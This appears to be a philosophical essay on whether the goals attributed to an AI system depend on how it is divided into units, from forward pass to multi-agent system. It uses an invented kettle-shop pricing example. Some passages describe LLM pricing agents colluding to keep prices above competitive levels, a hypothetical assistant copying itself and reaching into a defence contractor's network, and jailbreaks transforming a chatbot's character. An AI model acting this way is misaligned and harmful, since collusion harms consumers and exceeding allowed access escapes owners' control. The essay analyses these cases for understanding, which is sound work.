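# Whether the goals attributed to an AI system depend on how the system is divided up

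## The question and the levels at which an AI system can be described

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what a system does by saying that it pursues some outcome. People do this with one another, with their pets, and now with AI systems, as when they say that a chatbot "wants" to please or a coding tool "is trying" to pass the tests. There is seldom any doubt about who has the goal when it is a person, but there often is with an AI system, because the same activity belongs to a trained network, to one conversation with that network, to a product built around it, and perhaps to a team of such products. Any of these can be the unit, meaning the thing credited with the goal. Whether a goal credited to one unit also holds for the others is a question for philosophers, AI safety researchers and, more recently, lawyers.

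The legal version of the question is the most concrete. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, expect that law will sometimes have to penalise AI systems themselves, and a penalty deters only if it frustrates the goals of whatever is penalised. They imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults another company's models and uses many small, cheap ones to probe the router. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in that chain used a defence contractor's network. Nobody can say which AI did it, or even how many AIs there were. They argue that goals are not reliably tied to any one model or conversation, since a whole cluster may share a goal or its members may have competing ones.

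### An invented example

Suppose a small online shop sells kettles and uses a pricing assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The assistant has written "recommended price: £", and the network computes that the most likely continuation is "38". Someone who looked only at this computation and had to name a goal would say that the network is trying to predict text.

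The number is one small part of an 800-word pricing report that opens with the good news and answers the shop owner's question. Someone looking at the whole report would naturally say that the assistant wants to satisfy the user.

But the assistant can also change prices. Software around the network writes the 38 into the shop's catalogue and feeds the sales figures back to the network the next morning. Over some weeks the price rises slowly until sales drop, then falls by a pound and stays there. An observer who saw only the accounts would say the assistant is trying to raise the margin, the difference between what a kettle costs the shop and what it sells for.

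Three other sellers also have assistants, and the four systems exchange messages about stock and delivery times. After two months, every kettle costs about £41. When one seller cuts its price to £37, the others lower theirs within the hour, and then all four prices gradually rise again. A competition regulator looking at a chart of these prices might say that the four systems, as a group, are keeping prices high, although no owner asked for that and no single message proposed it.

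The "38" from that first evening belongs to all four stories.

The shop is imaginary, but according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), firms increasingly delegate pricing to algorithms, and LLM-based pricing agents collude in experiments. The paper adds that real deployments are too recent to have produced public data at scale. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for prices above the competitive level that come from algorithms nobody designed to collude. This definition describes an outcome and the absence of a plan, without attributing a goal to anyone.

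### The levels, from the token up

An LLM handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an LLM as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and produces another. The function depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed while people use the system. In the strict sense, "model" means only the trained network, fixed by its architecture and weights, apart from any particular use. A stranger may be using the model behind the kettle report for help with a school essay at the same moment.

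A forward pass is one run of the network's computation. It produces a probability for each possible next token. Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass. The kettle report took about a thousand passes.

The context is the sequence of tokens given to the model as input. Its maximum length is called the context window, and *Context Compaction Theory* notes that reasoning often gets worse well before the context reaches that length. In a product, the context usually begins with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software puts before every request. Nearly everything specific to the shop is in the context rather than in the weights. So if the system prompt includes the words "protect the margin", it is not obvious whether that instruction is part of the thing that has the goal or part of its surroundings.

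An episode is a whole run from first input to last output. It consists of many forward passes, each working on text that earlier passes helped to produce. A report written during an episode has a structure and a main point, though any single pass adds only one token to it.

The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and keeps its memory. Model and scaffold together make an LLM agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the result as a loop: plan a step, act through the available tools, observe what happened, repeat. (They call the software that runs the loop the "harness" and keep "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. Most of the questions about goals do not turn on this, and the wider sense of "scaffold" is simpler.)

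*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) lists four ways in which an LLM agent differs from the bare LLM. They differ in their inputs, their possible outputs, how long they interact with the environment, and how the processing between input and output is organised. All four differences appear in the kettle shop. The model alone can output the text "set the price to £38", but the price changes only when the scaffold acts on that text. The model alone also retains nothing from Monday's session to Tuesday's, so the pattern of creeping up and then stepping back, which is the best evidence for the margin goal, depends on records that the scaffold keeps.

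A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents that pass work or messages to one another. Reid and colleagues require only that the agents can affect what each other does or knows, whether by direct messages or by reading and writing the same files. They hold that the behaviour of such a system cannot be fully predicted from the design of any single agent. In conversations with industry in mid-2026, they also found that organisations rarely build these systems on purpose, and that coding tools are the main exception. The market level is therefore the least typical part of the kettle example.

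These levels do not nest neatly. The four sellers' assistants may all run on the same model, in which case there are four agents but one set of weights. A single conversation can move between computer chips in different places. It can also change models partway through, for instance when a product sends hard questions to a slower model, a case that *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses. That conversation involves two individuals if we count virtual instances (a virtual instance is a model as it runs in one conversation), but only one if we count the thread, the sequence of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another.

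### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Choosing a unit and choosing how to describe it are separate decisions. The standard account of the second comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three "stances" that a person can take towards a system to predict it.

A household thermostat illustrates the three stances. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of nature to predict that as the room cools, a metal strip will bend and touch a contact, and current will flow. From the design stance, we ignore the strip and assume that the device works as its makers intended, so with the dial at 20°C we expect the boiler to come on when the temperature falls below 20°C. From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get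 what it wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett gives an explanation of this last kind, in which the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was too cold, wanted the room warmer, and thought that closing the switch would help.

Describing a thermostat this way is roundabout. Bennett contrasts it with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Saying that the animal is looking for food identifies what its movements have in common, which a purely mechanical account would probably not do. Dennett's own example was the chess computer, which by 1971 was already too complicated for even its designers to predict its moves from the program. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move. For the same machine, the intentional stance suits the opponent, the design stance suits someone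 improving the program, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it.

An obvious worry is that this makes goals too easy to attribute. Dennett (1981) raised it himself in *True Believers*, using the example of the lectern in his lecture hall. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is correct but useless, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. In Dennett's view, a form of interpretationism, people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is a matter of objective fact, and anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires.

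Writers on AI mostly adopt the test but are more reserved about the conclusion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young count a system as having a goal if saying so is useful for predicting its behavioural tendencies. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" if people would associate its outputs with planning had a human produced them, and they disclaim any suggestion of humanlike understanding or intent. These definitions are enough to make the question about units meaningful, because if a goal is whatever predicts behaviour well, one can ask which goal predicts each unit's behaviour and compare the answers.

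### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The goal depends on how you divide the system up" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The mildest claim, the variety claim, is that different units have different goals. A bank wants to cut costs and its cashier wants a promotion, and both statements can be true because they concern different things. Similarly, the kettle agent might pursue a margin while the group of four sustains a high market price. The regulator may not have known this, but it is no more puzzling than the bank example.

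The redescription claim is that the same behaviour supports different goals when the system is divided differently. Suppose the system prompt includes "protect the margin". If the system is the whole agent, including the prompt, then "it wants to raise the margin" fits the log. If the system is only the model, the prompt is an outside input, and the goal that best fits the same log is "it does what its instructions ask", because we would expect the model to cut prices if the prompt said "clear the stock by Friday" instead.

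The goal attributed to a thermostat also depends on which parts are included. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to different sensors and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The mechanism, heat sensor and boiler together can fairly be described as wanting a warm room, but the mechanism alone can only be described as bringing some quantity back to a set level. Dennett thought that as a system gains more ways of perceiving and acting, it would work in fewer settings, until there is practically only one. LLMs don't fit this pattern well. They are far more complex internally than any thermostat, yet developers build them so that other people can use them for kettle shops, law firms and school essays.

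Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can draw the line around a thermostat in several places, and read its goal in several ways even after drawing it. They also use a result from inverse reinforcement learning, a field that infers the rewards that would make a given behaviour sensible. If every outcome earns a reward of exactly zero, then every course of action earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward "explains" anything a system could do. Ruling it out requires something besides behaviour, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, and the observer chooses that preference.

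The no-fact claim, that nothing settles which division is right, is the strongest of the three, and it does not follow from the other two. Several descriptions may fit the record so far while one predicts tomorrow's prices better than the rest, and on Dennett's test that would be a reason to prefer it. Abel and colleagues call the observer's prior choices (together, a frame) arbitrary, but they describe their argument as purely philosophical, leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive power as a possible principle. Dennett allowed that two rival interpretations of a person might work about equally well, with no fact as to which is correct, though he considered this possibility negligible in practice for human beings. His rival interpretations were also of one person, whose boundary nobody disputed, so extending his point to rival boundaries requires a further argument.

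The observation that the network only predicts text while the product pursues a profit margin supports only the first of these claims, the variety claim. The usual mistake is to infer the last claim from it, that the goals of AI systems depend on the observer.

### What a stable attribution would be

A goal attribution is stable if it keeps predicting correctly when the unit is larger, smaller or in a different place.

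The claim that the kettle agent "wants to raise the margin" can be tested by changing the unit being described. One way is to shrink the unit by removing the scaffold, giving the model the same facts in a single question, and seeing whether it still recommends the price that earns most. Another is to move the model into a scaffold for a charity that supplies kettles at cost. If it keeps nudging the price upwards there, against its instructions, the model has the goal in both settings. If it sets prices at cost, the margin goal belonged to the agent and the model supplied only the competence. A third way is to enlarge the unit to include the other three sellers and look for a day when undercutting them would pay. An agent that is after its own margin should undercut them that day.

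That last test can also fail in the other direction. In the mathematical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, high prices become harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience, because the impatient one gains more by undercutting the others. "The group keeps prices high" might describe four similar agents well but stop being true when one is replaced by a less patient agent.

An attribution that fails when the unit is moved to a new setting may still have been right in the original one. "It wants the room at 20°C" is a good guide to how a thermostat on the wall will behave, whatever the mechanism would do in a train. Stability across settings is also no evidence for an attribution that could never have failed. The lectern can be said to want to stay put in any room, and the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

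Stability is also a matter of degree, even for one unit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an LLM agent on reaching a goal square on a grid, then altered the grid. The agent's pursuit of the goal was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, but it was affected by goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that an attribution often will not survive the larger step from a bare model to an agent, but they concede that this is still an open empirical question.

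Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. Behavioural tests and incident reports usually concern one unit at a time, so they can support the variety claim but provide little evidence about the others. Formal theory can prove the redescription claim for a given class of systems by giving one behaviour and two divisions that yield different goals, but such a proof doesn't show how often deployed systems are like this. Experiments that change the scaffold but keep the model, or change the membership of a team, show where an attribution stops predicting behaviour. Studies of a model's internals may show whether anything inside it corresponds to the goal. Both kinds of study can favour one division over others, which counts against the no-fact claim without refuting it. A philosopher can always accept that one division predicts best but deny that this makes it the right one, and no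 experiment will settle that disagreement.

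## Philosophical arguments about which entity has the goals

Most philosophers who have asked which part of an AI system has the goals start from interpretationism, because it replaces a question about minds with one about prediction. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that the view requires little beyond an attribution that explains the system's behaviour well. The system doesn't have to contain anything in particular, be conscious, or even be clever.

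Much then depends on what "well" means. Dennett gives his fullest account of this in *Real Patterns* (1991), published twenty years after he introduced the three stances.

### When a pattern is real

A strip of 1,000 dots, each black or white, can be described by listing every dot, which takes 1,000 bits (yes-or-no answers). Dennett calls such a complete listing a bit map. If the dots come in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, except for ten dots of the wrong colour, a shorter description can state the rule and then give the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes about ten bits, so the whole description takes perhaps 150. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, and it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a coin toss had settled the colour of every dot, there would almost certainly be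 no such description.

A sender in a hurry can also leave out the exceptions and accept one wrong dot in a hundred. Attributing a goal similarly trades some accuracy for brevity. "It wants to raise the margin" will get some of the kettle prices wrong, but it replaces a long table of prices with six words.

Dennett's best-known example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule based on how many of their neighbours are on. An arrangement of five cells called the glider moves diagonally across the grid, although no individual cell moves and the rule doesn't refer to gliders. An observer who tracks gliders can predict where one will be in 400 steps without working through the whole grid 400 times. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses the glider to explain how a pattern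 can depend entirely on the underlying cells and still be distinct from them. Enthusiasts have built working computers out of streams of gliders, and the easiest way to predict what such a computer will do is to work out what it is computing.

A grid in Conway's Game of Life can be described in terms of cells, gliders or computers. Each description captures regularities at its own scale, and all of them can be true together. Interpretationism treats goals in the same way, so the variety claim, that different units have different goals, needs little further argument. But interpretationism doesn't justify attributing goals to every unit. There is no reason to attribute a fifth goal to the group of four pricing agents if an observer who knows their separate aims can predict the market just as easily without it.

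In 1991, Dennett also took ties between interpretations more seriously than he had before. He allowed that two interpreters of one person could attribute quite different beliefs and disagree about particular things the person will do next, yet predict equally well overall because they make different mistakes. One interpreter treats as noise what the other counts as part of the pattern. He held that both patterns would be real, that no deeper fact would decide between them, and that the choice would be up to the observer.

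This supports the claim that there is no fact of the matter only where rival descriptions fit the evidence equally well, and the rival descriptions of the kettle shop do not. A new system prompt could make "the agent wants a higher margin" false without making "the model wants to follow its instructions" false.

### Chalmers's candidates

Dennett mostly wrote about people, animals and machines with obvious boundaries, but David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), had to choose where to draw them. He starts by reporting hundreds of emails from people who have talked to a language model for weeks and believe that a new being, called "Aura" for example, has gradually emerged, with beliefs and projects of its own (quoted at length in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025). Whether or not Aura exists, we can still ask what these people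 were talking to.

Chalmers defines quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to avoid disputes about whether a system really has a mind. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires are defined the same way. An interpretationist would say that these are real beliefs and desires, but Chalmers leaves that open. He admits that a system can easily have them. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout and quasi-desires to travel all over it.

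Congdon thinks this test for quasi-desires is too easy to pass, because by the same test ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about its users. If the test is this easy to pass, the model, the server and the conversation may all have quasi-desires, and we need another criterion to choose which of them to treat as the unit.

*Where is the Mind?* sets out five criteria that Chalmers uses to identify the entity we talk to. That entity should really process the inputs and produce the outputs (interactivity), last through the conversation (persistence), and be one system (unity). Its apparent beliefs and desires should fit together (coherence), and the beliefs and desires a theorist attributes to it should be the ones it appears to have (faithfulness).

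He rejects the model for three reasons. It is an abstract function, which could exist without any computer running it. It stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to changes. And when computers run it, it behaves so differently across contexts that no single character fits it.

Only the model's incoherence matters much to whether it has goals. A model that runs on thousands of machines is no longer merely abstract, and something that never changes can have a goal, so long as the goal never changes either. The claim that a model is incoherent is about its behaviour, and could turn out to be false of some models. *Where is the Mind?* describes the limiting case, in which training leaves a model with only one persona to adopt and the argument for counting the model itself becomes stronger again.

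A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware that runs the model. It is a concrete object, but it may not run a whole conversation, because the conversation can move to other hardware between replies. The same chip may also be processing other people's conversations at the same time, so its behaviour is no more coherent than the model's.

The virtual instance avoids both problems, because it follows the conversation from chip to chip. Chalmers chooses the thread instead only because some products pass hard questions to a slower model, which replaces one virtual instance with another, yet the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. In the definition that Congdon quotes, the instances in a thread are linked because each receives the conversational history of the one before as its context. Chalmers calls this roughly a memory relation. He compares the choice to the television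 series *Severance*, whose office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. Anyone who thinks that memory and character make a person, and therefore that two people share each worker's body, has a reason to count threads. Chalmers leans that way but doesn't claim to settle the matter.

The step from virtual instance to thread depends on persistence, and persistence is on the list because Chalmers asks what people are talking to. Someone who asks what has a goal has less reason to insist on it. Suppose the slower model is much more cautious than the fast one. A single goal for the thread will then predict many of the replies badly, and it would be better to say that two things with different goals took turns. (*Where is the Mind?* also favours the virtual instance over the thread, on the basis of how the network carries information forward.)

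Congdon objects that two companies' models could, in principle, write alternate tokens of the same answer. Congdon expects that the answer would still be coherent, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist token by token. That seems to be the wrong conclusion, because if the answer did keep to one aim, attributing the aim to the thread would predict this and attributing it to either model alone would not, which is what Chalmers needs. Congdon's better objection is that a user can tell the assistant to play a villain, or to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, and its apparent desires reverse or vanish at once although the thread continues. The memory that holds a thread together therefore doesn't keep its goals constant.

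The kettle agent has the opposite problem. Suppose that each morning its scaffold opens a fresh context and supplies the sales figures, but not the previous day's conversation. By Chalmers's definition, each day starts a new thread, but the margin goal is apparent only in the agent's behavior over weeks. Although a unit that depends on conversational memory suits a chatbot, an agent that stores its records in a spreadsheet needs a wider unit that includes the scaffold.

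### How finely to divide

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman assume interpretationism and look for entities whose behavior an observer can predict by attributing to them a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. According to *Where is the Mind?*, they agree with Chalmers that the model is not such an entity. The same weights may produce a tutor that withholds the answer so that a pupil will find it, a search assistant that gives it immediately, and a swindler in a crime novel. A list of desires covering all of these would need so many conditions that it would amount to a list of contexts.

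Goldstein wrote in a comment on the newsletter pauldfr that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that looking for one set that fits the overall model is misguided. *Tools agents and sycophantic things*, an essay on applying the intentional stance to chatbots, also takes a single interaction as the unit.

One could defend the view that the model has goals by giving it a single desire, to do whatever the context calls for. This is simple and fits any behavior, but it explains very little until someone specifies what the context calls for, much like saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. A desire to follow instructions is a better candidate, since a model can disobey, but it explains little about the many things that instructions leave open. A more promising defense is that the model might have a few goals while each conversation with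 it has many more. Congdon notes that some preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, do seem to persist across conversations, though these are sparse. Interpretationism allows this division, but only testing could show how many goals there are.

Smaller units may be easier to fit, but accuracy is only one of the things Goldstein and Lederman want from an interpretation. As *Where is the Mind?* summarises them, it must also be powerful, so that it predicts a lot, and tractable, so that people can use it. These requirements limit how finely a system should be divided. A single forward pass has a very simple aim, such as putting "kettle" after "electric". An interpretation of that pass may be perfectly accurate, but it predicts only one token, and the next pass needs another interpretation. Covering the kettle report this way would take about a thousand of them, which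 amounts to the bit map in a different notation. "It wants to satisfy the user" roughly covers the whole report in one phrase. It makes sense to stop dividing when a further division would lose more predictive power than it gained in accuracy.

There is no sharp line between one unit and the next. It may be better to treat a conversation that turns from recipes to a villain's monologue as two units, and a week of near-identical sessions as one. The cluster of home-network AIs that Arbel and colleagues imagine would be an even larger unit, if its members did share a goal.

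These arguments all depend on there being some stable goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein thought there was strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world, but left open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They saw models' behaviour in games as only a promising sign. The models they wrote about in 2024 did far less on their own than current agents do.

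### Birch's illusion and the Dungeons and Dragons reply

A goal that lasts through a conversation seems to need an owner that lasts as long, and Jonathan Birch denies that there is one. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. One step may run in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", in which a routing mechanism sends different inputs through different sub-networks. In a passage that Keeling and Street quote, Birch says that the only continuity is a textual record of the earlier steps. Two doctors do not become one person because the second has read the first one's clinical notes. He concludes that users are under a "persisting interlocutor illusion", related to the illusion that makes people see purposes in cartoon triangles moving around a screen.

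The fact that processing moves between machines is weaker evidence about an AI system's goals than it seems. A chess program that moved to a different server after every turn would still play to win. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a reply to Birch, compares this to an online shopping cart, which has no single machine behind it but reliably keeps what the customer put in. The comparison to doctors working from the same notes is also poor. Keeling and Street point out that two running copies of one model have identical dispositions, which two doctors never do, so the same notes will lead both copies to continue in the same way. The sub-networks are also less separate than Birch's description suggests. *Where is the Mind?* notes that every token passes through the same attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, whichever expert sub-networks handle the rest.

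Birch's main concern, though, is consciousness and what it takes for a mind to persist, and the way past states influence present ones may matter a great deal for that. Even if all his premises are true, the description "it wants to satisfy the user" could still predict the conversation. One may suspect, however, that the description applies only to a role, and that a role is not an additional entity, just as a part in a play is not an extra person. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend a similar attitude in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. If a chatbot plays a role, we can describe the role in ordinary psychological words without attributing to the model human characteristics that it lacks.

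Keeling and Street accept the comparison with role-play but argue that it supports a different conclusion about chatbots. In their example, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who snaps at the bard, Cadenza, whenever he speaks out of turn. Callum plays Cadenza, and to decide what Cadenza should do next, he has to work out what the Queen wants. He can't do that by monitoring Roberta's neurons. So if the test for having desires is whether attributing them helps to predict behaviour, the Queen seems to have them.

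Keeling and Street nevertheless deny that the Queen has desires of her own. They take her desires to be just part of what Roberta has in mind. An explanation with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, predicts the game as well as an explanation with four. It also works when Roberta does something grossly out of character and Callum breaks off to object, and when they are not playing at all.

They argue that this simplification does not work for a chatbot, because nobody corresponds to Roberta. Several models may contribute to one character, and even a single model, they say, has no coherent psychology apart from the character. They cite a 2026 study by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, which found that outside the usual dialogue between user and assistant, trained assistants behave much like models without that training and produce text that psychology does not help explain.

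Keeling and Street also reject the idea that the user plays both parts, as the castaway Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. They imagine that a brother joins Chuck on the island and that each man separately predicts Wilson's behaviour in psychological terms. Their predictions have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could show either of them to be wrong. Two users who predict whether an assistant will refuse a request can both find out, and will revise their predictions in the same direction. Keeling and Street conclude that the beliefs and desires plausibly belong to the character, which exists in the conversation between user and model. The character can therefore continue when the model changes, just as the Dread Pirate Roberts of *The Princess Bride* continues when a new man takes the name.

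The Wilson argument is good because it separates useful attributions from sentimental ones and describes an experiment that somebody could run. The argument from Dungeons and Dragons is weaker. It concludes that the Queen has no mind partly because another explanation also covers the moments when the character breaks. Chatbot characters break as well. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's training, can transform a character in a single turn, and Keeling and Street suggest that a new character may then have replaced the old. Treating the model as something that continues text in keeping with its context explains both characters and the switch between them. By the same standard, that ought to count in favour of explaining the chatbot's behaviour at the level of the model.

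They answer that such an account is not psychological and is too unwieldy for predicting what the character will do. This is plausible for a rich character, but they concede the point for a thin one. If a user types "You are a pirate", that instruction and the model's tendency to predict text are probably enough to explain the pirate talk. So whether a character has goals depends on how much more there is to it than the instruction that produced it, which needs to be measured.

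Keeling and Street's view also has an odd result for agents, because it says the character exists only while it shares a conversation with a user or another language model. At three in the morning, the kettle agent interacts only with the shop's catalogue, so by that condition the character no longer exists, although the agent's prices are as predictable as they were at noon. Keeling and Street also set aside whether interpretationism is true, so someone who rejects it, as Birch may, has no reason to accept their conclusion.

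### Whether any of these units has goals of its own

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that a language model has no goals of its own. They draw on embodied theories of mind, on which an agent is something like an organism: it keeps itself in existence by what it does, and some outcomes are good or bad for it as a result. A language model fails on individuality, because it is not the product of its own activity and its activity doesn't directly affect it. It fails on normativity, because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It is also only partly the source of its interactions with the world. They examine the extensions that developers use to make models more agent-like, but still describe ChatGPT as a linguistic automaton, a library that talks, which carries out tasks for purposes that are not its own.

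By this standard, the kettle agent's margin goal belongs to the shop's owner. An interpretationist can accept nearly all of that and still say that the agent has the goal. A chess computer didn't choose to play chess either, but its opponent can still predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. The two sides mean different things by "having a goal", since Barandiaran and Almendros care where the goal came from and Dennett cares whether attributing it helps predict behavior. Where the goal came from also matters in practice. If the margin goal comes entirely from the owner's instruction, it should disappear when the owner deletes the instruction. If prices keep rising after that, the goal has some other source, and the owner will want to know whether it is the weights, the stored records or the messages from other sellers.

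Shanahan takes an intermediate position, in which the answer changes as developers add parts to the system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he urges caution about using the word "belief" for a simple chatbot because it has no way of checking anything, such as by going to look whether a pot is full of water. Less caution is needed when the system has vision, and less still when it has a camera and a robot's limbs. His *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) extends the point, to a degree, to goals and intentions, and suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory might one day justify talk of needs, desires and selfhood.

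If Shanahan is right, an agent built on a model might literally have a goal, while the bare model has one only in a manner of speaking. The kettle agent can observe the results of its actions, since it sets a price and sees what sells. The scaffold would then be part of the reason for saying that there is a goal at all, and an experiment that removed the scaffold to find the model's "real" goal might remove the goal itself.

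### Letting the purpose choose the unit

One can accept most of these candidates without ranking them. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) criticize much of the literature for assuming an answer to the question of identity without any framework for counting. They propose four levels and, according to *Where is the Mind?*, hold that different contexts call for counting at different levels. Shanahan similarly suggests in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that what a language model's "I" refers to may vary with the context.

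The right way to divide up an AI system can depend on the purpose, as it does in ordinary counting. A newsagent with 200 copies of nine titles has nine newspapers when choosing what to stock and 200 when carrying them in from the van, but there is still a fact about how many newspapers are in the shop. Similarly, an engineer who wants to train away a bad habit has to consider the model, because training changes the weights. Someone deciding whether to trust the advice on the screen is better off considering the conversation thread, including everything already in it. The competition regulator needs to consider the four sellers' agents together. Given the purpose, each of these people can pick the wrong unit and make bad predictions as a result.

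Goal attributions depend on the purpose they serve, but this does little to support the claim that there is no fact about which entity has the goals. People usually have more particular questions, which can be answered even if there is no answer to which unit is *the* one with the goals. But people can go wrong by carrying an attribution from one purpose to another without noticing. For example, a company might test a model in a chat window, find that it "wants to be fair to customers", and then give it control of a shop's prices. Both the purpose and the unit have changed, so the finding may no longer hold.

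Argument alone cannot settle whether a character's goals survive a change of model. Philosophers can show that scattered hardware does not by itself prevent a goal from lasting, or that a goal at one level is compatible with another goal at the next. But the arguments for a particular unit nearly all rest on some premise about behaviour. Chalmers, like Goldstein and Lederman, needs models to be incoherent across contexts, and Keeling and Street need characters to stay more or less intact when the model changes. These premises may be true of one product and false of another. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that examining a network's internals is not enough either, because methods that match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless researchers combine them with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. One such test would be to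 change the model behind a long-running character without telling its users, and then see how many of their predictions about it start to fail.

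## Theories of where an agent ends

The philosophers who argue about chatbots start with a short list of candidates, such as the model and the thread, and ask which of them behaves as though it had goals. A more technical literature covers the more basic question of what separates any agent from its environment. Much of this literature comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

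### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to decide where an agent's boundary lies, and has to make three further choices before calling anything an agent. They build on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, for which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Barandiaran and Almendros later used much the same conditions to deny that ChatGPT has goals of its own. Abel and colleagues divide normativity in two, so in their version an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it perceives in order to reach that goal.

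Checking for individuality requires someone to choose the boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of how the person acts and perceives, or just another object in the room, depending on what the person is doing. Likewise, the kettle agent's sales spreadsheet may be part of the agent or part of its surroundings, depending on what the agent is doing.

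Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires choosing which causes to consider. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its wings with its own energy. Kenton and colleagues, who devised a causal test for agents, acknowledge that its result depends on which variables are in the causal model.

The third choice is which principle to use to rule out trivial goals, such as attributing to Dennett's lectern the goal of staying where it is. If the principle is adaptivity, it is also necessary to decide which changes in behaviour count. A thermostat looks adaptive because it behaves differently at 18°C and 22°C, but it also looks as if it follows a fixed rule because it always does the same thing at 18°C. Similarly, a language model whose replies become more cautious during a conversation may be adapting to the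 user, or it may be an unchanging function receiving increasingly long inputs.

Once someone has chosen a boundary, a system has agency if it meets the other three conditions, each of which also requires a choice. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame made up of these four choices. They expect the same problem to arise under any other definition of agency.

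They give no formal proof and no mathematical definition of a frame, although they suspect that the field already has the pieces. A proof would have to deal with a gap in the argument. Some of their supporting claims are only that some systems count as agents under one reasonable choice and not under another, which doesn't show that the verdict changes for every system. A hungry fox might pass all four tests on any choices anyone would seriously propose. Its agency would still be relative to a frame, in the sense that nobody could check it without choosing one, but it wouldn't vary from frame to frame.

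*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) suggests what the mathematics could look like, although it starts from its own theory. It defines an agent only after the theorist has specified what counts as outside, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what upkeep keeps the object going. The candidate must then be able to stay within some safe range, hold together as an object for long enough, and have available actions that affect the outside. How far ahead the theorist looks would matter a lot for a language model. A single forward pass does not change the kettle shop's catalogue before the pass ends, but over a whole episode the model's output can change every price in it.

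### What moves when the boundary moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that the choice of boundary between agent and environment affects ordinary calculations in reinforcement learning. Suppose a program is learning to play a video game. Its developers usually shrink each picture of the screen before the neural network receives it. This step can be counted as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the program runs identically either way. But theorists judge such programs by the best score a player could expect from each situation, and a player who sees the full picture may be able to do better than one who sees only the shrunken version.

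Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't distinguish the situations, so it estimates the reward as 0.5 in both. If the step that merges A and B is part of the agent, the environment still presented one or the other, and the estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time. If that step is part of the environment, there is only one situation, in which the action gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the estimate is exactly right.

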